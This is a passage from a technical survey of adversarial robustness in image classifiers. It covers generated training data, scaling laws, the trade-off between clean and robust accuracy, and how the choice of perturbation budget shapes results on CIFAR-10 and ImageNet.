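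The remedy was to track robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the version of the network that scored highest. This alone matched nearly all the improvements on PGD training that other researchers had reported by then, so they had probably compared many of their methods with an overfitted baseline. RobustBench lists Rice and colleagues' network, trained without extra images, at 53.42% robust accuracy. That is nine points above the 2017 network, but Rice and colleagues' network is about twice as wide.

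Early stopping limits the damage from too little data, but it leaves most of the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, and closing that gap required more training images.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Carmon and colleagues took their extra training images from a large collection of small web photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label about 500,000 of the photographs, and then ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and these photographs together. Some of the new labels were wrong, but the method tolerates that. The Gaussian model offers a possible explanation for why this works. In that model, a little labelled data is enough to train a good ordinary classifier, which can then label the many further examples that robustness requires.

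Suitable photographs are hard to find for most datasets, so researchers turned to image generators. The most successful were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image through many denoising steps. The generators used for these records were trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. With 100 million generated images, a WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, nearly matching the best network then trained with extra photographs. A much smaller ResNet-18 reached 58.50% with the same generated images, more than the 57.14% that the WideResNet-70-16 reached with the original images alone.

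A generator can help even when it has seen only the original 50,000 images. A network that trains on the same images hundreds of times can learn to resist perturbations of those images without becoming much more robust on new ones, and a steady supply of new images makes that much less likely. Better generators also help because their images are closer to real ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained one network entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the previous record holders that had also used real images.

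### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

The main aim of Bartoldson and colleagues was to find out how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven versions of the generators that produced images of different quality. Their measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's test loss. For images as good as real ones, the formula is

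L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second as the data grows, and E remains however large both become. Worse images raise both E and the amount of data needed.

Developers of language models use this kind of formula to divide a computing budget between model size and data. With good generated images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for roughly ten times the weights and ten times the images. With the worst generator, putting more of the budget into the network worked better because more bad images helped little.

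By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network on more images. It had 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and scored 71.59% instead of 70.69%. Their record network, which scored 73.71%, was trained on 500 million samples. Its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about as many as some early large language models, although CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and its images are 32 pixels wide.

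The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Matching human accuracy, which is also estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than the record run. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The exact figures are unreliable because the forecast assumes the same kind of network and training and extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. But scaling alone would be impractical even if the figures were off by a large factor.

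### Images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that no longer match their labels. To check, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. They labelled the altered versions first, then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the altered versions.

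If people got all the other 7,371 images right, the average person would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, which labelled the same images, would score 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. Some of the invalid images no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had in effect turned the image into one of another class. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

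This weakens the usual test's assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows. It also means 100% was never a fair target for CIFAR-10 networks at this perturbation size. The size of the correction is uncertain because there were only three labellers, all from the team, and nobody had designed the attacks to fool people. Even on the corrected figures, the network is 17 points below the human estimate.

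### ImageNet

ImageNet researchers usually set the budget at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 value. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from multi-step training on ImageNet and suspected that it would take much larger models. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They trained their largest network, which had a billion weights, on a collection of more than a billion web images. It reached a record 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 59.6%.

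To save computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with attacks of only one or two steps, then finished with a short period of three-step attacks on full-size images. In tests on a small network, the second stage raised accuracy under PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. The record run used about 12 times the computation of the previous best, and they estimated that it would have used about 250 times as much as the previous best without these savings.

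Web images come with captions instead of category labels. A separate, fixed network turned each caption into a vector, and the image network learned to produce a vector for each image that matched that image's caption better than the other captions in the batch. The attack perturbed the image to worsen that match.

The table gives some of the runs that led up to the record, with accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

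| Vision transformer | Largest training set | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K, 13 million images | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K, 13 million images | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION-400M, 400 million images | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion images | 68.2% |

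Going from the large to the huge network gained 0.2 points on the original dataset and 2.2 points on one ten times the size. Gowal and colleagues' networks had shown the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The runs on bigger datasets also lasted longer, which accounts for some of their advantage. When Wang and colleagues held training length fixed, switching the large network from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K still gained 1.4 points. They saw no sign of saturation at the largest scale.

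### Work since 2024

Progress on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has stopped for now. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 networks that RobustBench listed for the standard budget, and the newest dated from 2024. The survey ranks a MeanSparse network first, but it uses an AutoAttack score that RobustBench has since corrected, so 73.71% is the highest figure on the leaderboard that still stands.

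A better result could exist without appearing on the leaderboard. No ImageNet network in Bunzel's survey has a clean accuracy above 81.5%, so the survey does not include the ImageNet record holder, at 83.9%. The lack of new CIFAR-10 entries may also be due more to cost and a shift of interest to other problems than to any hard limit.

Smaller studies still start from nearly the same baseline robust accuracy as earlier ones. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD training and no added images, and it scored 44.28% under AutoAttack. They then added a small module that rescales the network's internal activations. During training, the module also produces a version with the scaling reversed, as an example of what the network should avoid. The module raised accuracy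 under AutoAttack to 47.28%, while seven earlier modules gave between 43.4% and 46.2%. The gain was three points under AutoAttack, compared with more than nine under a 20-step PGD attack, which is a weaker test.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, examined whether large datasets make networks robust without adversarial training. They tested 36 existing vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on altered images, including some overlaid with geometric patterns. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point fall in the attacks' average success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3.2-point fall. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by about 13 points.

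Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data. These results have little bearing on the CIFAR-10 record, because the alterations were plainly visible and the attacks did not use the models' gradients. They do suggest that data quality matters in this setting too.

### A forecast with numbers

The 2017 forecast gave no date or target, but a later one did. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group opened a contest to predict the best results on four benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark.

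The combined forecast for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in June 2022 was 70.4%, but the outcome was 66.6%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress fell short of the forecast. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the best model reached 50.3%. The CIFAR-10 result was near the edge of the range the forecasters had thought likely, but inside it. The results on MATH and on a test of specialized knowledge were outside their 90% ranges.

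Steinhardt found the contrast "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly. One benchmark over one year is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and he acknowledged that the prizes were small and that the contest's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be. The 66.6% matches the record listed on RobustBench for March 2021, five months before the contest opened, so the forecasters had expected about four points of progress over the year and there was none. The record did not pass the predicted 70.4% until 2023, and it was 73.71% when the contest's last forecasts came due in June 2025.

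## The cost in ordinary accuracy

PGD-trained networks still make more mistakes on unmodified images than ordinary networks do, even though robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by 30 points since 2017. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unmodified test images, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary network of the same size.

The loss in ordinary accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each version at the budget it was trained with.

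| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

This result was surprising because training on altered copies of images, such as flipped or cropped ones, usually raises accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it on the full datasets. Using clean images for half of each training batch recovered five points of clean accuracy at 8/255 but lowered robust accuracy by four.

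### A task where the trade-off is unavoidable

To explain the loss in accuracy, Tsipras and colleagues built a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to η·y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

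With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 lies around 0.03 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature that far against the label, which moves the average to around 0.03 in the wrong direction and makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget is far too small to flip the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

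Tsipras and colleagues proved that a cleverer classifier cannot escape this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%. The proof depends on the attack giving the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. An attacked example whose first feature is right therefore looks just like a clean example of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

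The first feature is wrong on 5% of clean examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies at most 1% of all examples, so it must get at least four fifths of that 5% right by following the weak features. The attack reverses the weak features, which makes the 95% of examples whose first feature is right look like clean examples whose first feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets at least four fifths of them wrong, leaving at most 19% of all examples correct. On the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label, and the classifier could get these right only by misclassifying far more of the clean examples.

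The limit rises quickly as the required clean accuracy falls, from 76% at a clean accuracy of 96% to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%. The classifier that uses only the first feature achieves a clean accuracy of 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract ε, which is larger. More data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is built into the task.

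The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict whatever the training method, but not that classifying photographs resembles this task. People seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a classifier can do both. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

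### Fragile features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real images. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value, multiplied by the label, is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. The fragile features are those that are useful but not robust.

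Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from fragile features alone. For each training image, such as a dog, they picked a new class, such as cat. They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and changed its label to "cat". To a person the picture still shows a dog, so the whole training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test set, with unmodified images and correct labels.

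If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
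| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, the perturbations might also have made the images look very slightly more like cats in a robust way. Gabriel Goh found in a separate analysis that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed version guards against this by relabelling, for instance, every dog as a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn that dog shapes mean "cat" and misclassify real dogs. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

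In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new images had some robustness. When they built the images from an ordinary network's activations instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

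These experiments show that ordinary networks can get much of their accuracy from patterns that an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training teaches a network to avoid these patterns, but the experiments don't prove that avoiding them must reduce accuracy, since the robust features might be enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one that is equally accurate.

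Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful about the original images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs".

### TRADES and its trade-off weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance between robustness and accuracy an explicit setting. They split a classifier's robust error into its ordinary error and its boundary error, which is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a robust error of about 56%, made up of 12.7 points of ordinary error and about 43 points of boundary error.

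PGD training lowers a single loss that mixes the two parts. TRADES gives each its own term:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's vector of output probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by 1/λ, measures how far the worst allowed perturbation can move the output from its value on the clean image. It doesn't use the true label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

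The inner maximum again comes from PGD, but the attack cannot start from the clean image, where the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to the image first.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
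|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point and loses 2.1. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of weights lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

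PGD training did not give the best available balance between clean and robust accuracy. On the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES with a robustness weight of 1 reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for PGD training. With a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% and 56.6%, though AutoAttack later lowered the second figure to 53.1%. A better training method can therefore improve both accuracies, even though each method has to trade one for the other at some point.

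### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. Accuracy and robustness must conflict if an attacker can turn images of two different classes into the same image, which requires the originals to lie within 2ε of each other. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels.

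| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

All four distances are more than 2ε, excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The MNIST classes are far enough apart even at the ε of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The proof doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the classes overlap because the random noise has no upper limit.

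The proof assumes access to every image that could belong to each class, whereas a learner has only examples. The distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. Under the ℓ∞ norm, two photographs are far apart if even one pixel value differs a lot, as happens with almost any two photographs, including two of the same class. A perturbed image may also stop looking like its original class without coming near any other image in the dataset. This happened in the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, where people could no longer identify many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues' result does rule out the explanation that benchmark images of different classes are too close together.

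Training runs on CIFAR-10 suggest that generalization is the main difficulty. A PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly, and about 93% of them under a ten-step PGD attack. On clean test images, its accuracy was 83.5%, a drop of 16 points, compared with six for an ordinary network.

Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training to improve generalization, reduced the problem in some cases. With one TRADES setting on the SVHN house-number dataset, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.4 points.

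### How more data reduces the cost

If poor generalization causes the drop in clean accuracy, more data should reduce it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that the gap between ordinary and PGD training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more of the labelled images.

They also showed how extra training examples can do harm even when every label is correct. Suppose the correct prediction from three inputs is always the first input, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 0). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 0. Many sets of weights fit it, and a learner that selects the smallest weights that fit ends up with (0, 0, 0). Now add the example (1, 1, 0), with the correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first weight is now closer to its correct value,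 but the second, which was correct before, is now wrong. If the first input has a variance of 1 in new data and the second has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

Adversarial training likewise adds correctly labelled examples, and a large network can fit them in many ways, some of which can distort its predictions on other inputs. In this account, enough data rules out the fits that cause distortion, so the loss of ordinary accuracy eventually disappears.

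Tsipras and colleagues had found that the drop in ordinary accuracy appeared as the training set grew, which seems to contradict this. Min and colleagues, whose work Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, suggest how both findings could be right. In their simple model, the drop first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing, provided the perturbations are too small to change the correct answer. With larger perturbations, a trade-off remains no matter how much data there is.

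Raghunathan and colleagues then tested robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues had used to add unlabelled photographs, with both an ordinary and an adversarial loss. They proved that the method never increases the ordinary error in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data. They have no such proof for neural networks, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest the same.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
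|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD, with the same photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with the same photographs | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The photographs help ordinary training too, so the fair comparison is between networks that both use them. On that basis, the loss in ordinary accuracy from PGD training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. PGD training then reduced total errors if more than about 7% of inputs were adversarial, compared with about 16% before.

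Some kinds of robustness don't lower clean accuracy. Networks trained to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image scored 95.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary network.

The evidence suggests that limited data causes much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. It is still unknown whether unlimited data would remove all of it, because no experiment has come close to that limit and a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some images show.

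### The gap in published models

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary network would score, so the loss in ordinary accuracy is hard to see. In July 2026, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* added that figure for all 186 models on RobustBench's four leaderboards. One leaderboard is for CIFAR-100, which has images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes.

The most informative comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture. Bunzel found a published accuracy for such a network in 90 cases, which he calls direct matches. In another 94 he used a related architecture as a proxy, such as the smaller WideResNet-40-8 for the WideResNet-70-16. Two models had no match. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

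| Leaderboard | Models | All matches | Direct matches only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 network, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is the accuracy he gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The direct matches avoid this apparent mix-up between datasets, but there are only ten of them.

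Other choices make the gaps look smaller than they are. Many of the robust networks trained on additional or generated images, while most ordinary networks of the same design did not. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the accuracies from the original training recipes, although improved recipes exist. The comparison with the best ordinary model makes the gap look larger than it is, because it also includes differences in architecture and training data unrelated to robustness.

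These averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. They make half as many mistakes on clean images as the 2017 network did and are far more robust. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model.

### Gentler perturbations and mixed classifiers

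Some of the remaining loss in clean accuracy may not improve robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a perturbation of just 0.8/255. Perturbing these images much less than usual during training hardly changed robust accuracy and could raise clean accuracy, whereas weaker perturbations of the other images greatly reduced robustness. A network apparently learns little from a full-strength attack on an image that it can barely classify.

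Another approach leaves training unchanged and combines two trained networks, one ordinary and one robust. The mixed classifier takes a weighted average of their output probabilities, with a weight α of at least one half on the robust network. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks are often extremely confident in the wrong answer when attacked.

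MixedNUTS therefore treats the ordinary network's top choice as 100% certain, whatever its actual confidence. Suppose that α is 0.8, the ordinary network chooses "dog", and the robust network gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%. The mixed scores are 0.56 for cat and 0.36 for dog, so the final answer is the robust network's "cat". If the robust network had given cat only 40% and dog 30%, the scores would be 0.32 and 0.44, and the final answer would be "dog". On clean images, the ordinary network is more accurate and can correct the robust network's low-confidence mistakes. Under attack, the robust network's high-confidence answers usually override the ordinary network's errors.

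Bai and colleagues widen the difference in confidence further by transforming the robust network's logits. The transformation has only three adjustable numbers, so neither network needs retraining. On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust network and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. A mixed classifier also has the highest clean accuracy, 95.23%, on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard that Bunzel surveyed.

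Treating the ordinary network's top choice as certain removes that network's gradient, and removing gradients has often made weak defences look strong. Bai and colleagues designed attacks that work around the missing gradient and used them alongside AutoAttack, so their result is more credible than most early claims for such defences. The robust network still supplies all the robustness, and the user has to run two networks for every image.

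### Robust networks as a starting point for other tasks

Adversarial training also changes what a network learns in ways that can be useful. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones. When they attacked the robust networks with much larger perturbations than those allowed in training, the altered images often looked like real members of another class.

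Features like these may carry over better to new problems. Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to a task with less data, which is called transfer learning. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet but often more accurate after being adapted to other image-classification tasks. A robust network can therefore be a better starting point for a new task despite its lower accuracy on ImageNet.

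## The size of the perturbations defended against

Almost every robust accuracy quoted so far applies to a single perturbation budget per dataset: 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Training gives no guarantee of robustness to larger changes, so a robust accuracy means little unless the reader knows how large a change the budget allows.

### What the standard budgets allow

Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to reflect which images look alike to people, so that no change within the set would alter the correct label. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a change of about 0.1 per pixel meets this condition for nearly black-and-white images such as MNIST digits. Mądry and colleagues trained against perturbations three times that size.

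A perturbation budget can be judged by how much contrast it lets an attacker remove. An attacker who can darken a light region by ε and lighten a dark one by ε can erase any difference of up to 2ε. A white MNIST stroke has the value 1 and the black background 0. With ε = 0.3, the attacker can bring them to 0.7 and 0.3, which still leaves a readable digit. With ε = 0.4, they become 0.6 and 0.4. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, producing the uniform grey square that Mądry and colleagues described.

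On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 can hide differences of up to 6% of the full pixel range, and on ImageNet 4/255 can hide about 3%. Most objects stand out from their backgrounds by much more. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, but they halve the limit to 4/255 for the house numbers in SVHN because many of those photographs have low contrast. They also found that high-contrast CIFAR-10 images keep their apparent class under large perturbations, while low-contrast images lose it under smaller ones. No single budget suits every image, and in their labelling study Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images for which even 8/255 was too much.

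### Beyond the training budget

Robustness does not extend far past the perturbation size used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they attacked it with slightly larger ones. The thresholds in the network's first layer remove background changes of up to 0.3 but probably let slightly larger ones through.

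CIFAR-10 networks lose accuracy more gradually as perturbations grow. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD at 8/255 and tested it with GAMA, a strong 100-step gradient attack. The network scored 81.1% on clean images, 49.0% at 8/255, 30.8% at 12/255 and 15.8% at 16/255. Doubling the perturbation size from 8/255 to 16/255 removed about two thirds of the network's robust accuracy.

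### Training at larger budgets

The obvious remedy is to train with larger perturbations. Addepalli and colleagues tried this with several methods, all on a ResNet-18. The last three columns of the table give accuracy under GAMA at each attack budget.

| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% |
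| PGD | 10/255 | 79.4% | 49.3% | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 20.2% | 10.1% |
| OA-AT | 16/255 | 80.2% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 22.7% |

Doubling the budget in PGD training raised accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Even if every attack used the full 16/255, the network trained at the larger budget would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 60% of inputs were adversarial. TRADES trained at 16/255 was less accurate than TRADES trained at the smaller budget at every attack budget in the table, including 16/255.

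Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict in the training objective. At 16/255, an attack on a robust network can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the network is still trained to label the image a frog. It therefore has to disregard some of the features that separate real frogs from real deer. Addepalli and colleagues see no practical value in robustness at 32/255, where many images change class outright.

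Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), handles the two kinds of perturbation differently. It raises the budget gradually, training in the usual way up to 12/255 and then alternating between two attacks. The first penalizes visible changes, measured by how far the perturbation shifts the network's internal features, and the network is trained to keep its original prediction. The second is an ordinary gradient attack, which may produce the half-frog, half-deer. For this attack, the training target allows the prediction to move part of the way towards "deer". By the end of training, the target gives 80% weight to the network's prediction on the clean image and 20% to its prediction on a still more heavily perturbed version.

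OA-AT kept clean accuracy near 80% and beat PGD training at 8/255 on all three attack budgets, but it was far from solving the problem at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues also tested a wider network against two attacks that use no gradients, which tend to leave the object recognizable. At 16/255, OA-AT classified 35.3% of images correctly, compared with 30.9% for the best earlier method they tested.

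The table also shows that the choice of budget can decide which network looks more robust. Of the two PGD-trained networks at the extremes, the one trained at 8/255 does better at 8/255 but worse at 12/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore object to ranking defences at a single budget, as RobustBench does. They search for the smallest perturbation that makes a network misclassify each image, then plot the share of images it still classifies correctly at each perturbation size. When they ran AutoAttack at budgets other than RobustBench's, nearly every defence changed rank, and all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm. They propose ranking each model by how far its whole curve falls below the best result any model achieves at each size.

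### When the true label changes

Training at large perturbation budgets can also create a new weakness. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studied invariance attacks, in which the attacker changes what the image shows but the network's answer stays the same.

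The extreme case is a network that gives every image the same label, because no change to an image can alter the label. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, an MNIST network that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Rounding protects it against most small changes. But an image that a person reads as a 4 can round to the same pixels as a 1 if the pixels in the extra strokes fall just below the threshold.

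Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed why every perturbation budget leaves a network open to at least one of two kinds of error. The smallest change that turns an image of a 3 into another digit, say a 5, has some size ε*. Because distance in pixel values matches human perception poorly, some changes larger than ε* still leave a clear 3. A network trained with a budget below ε* may misclassify these images. If the budget is above ε*, training teaches the network to label an image "3" even after it has become a 5.

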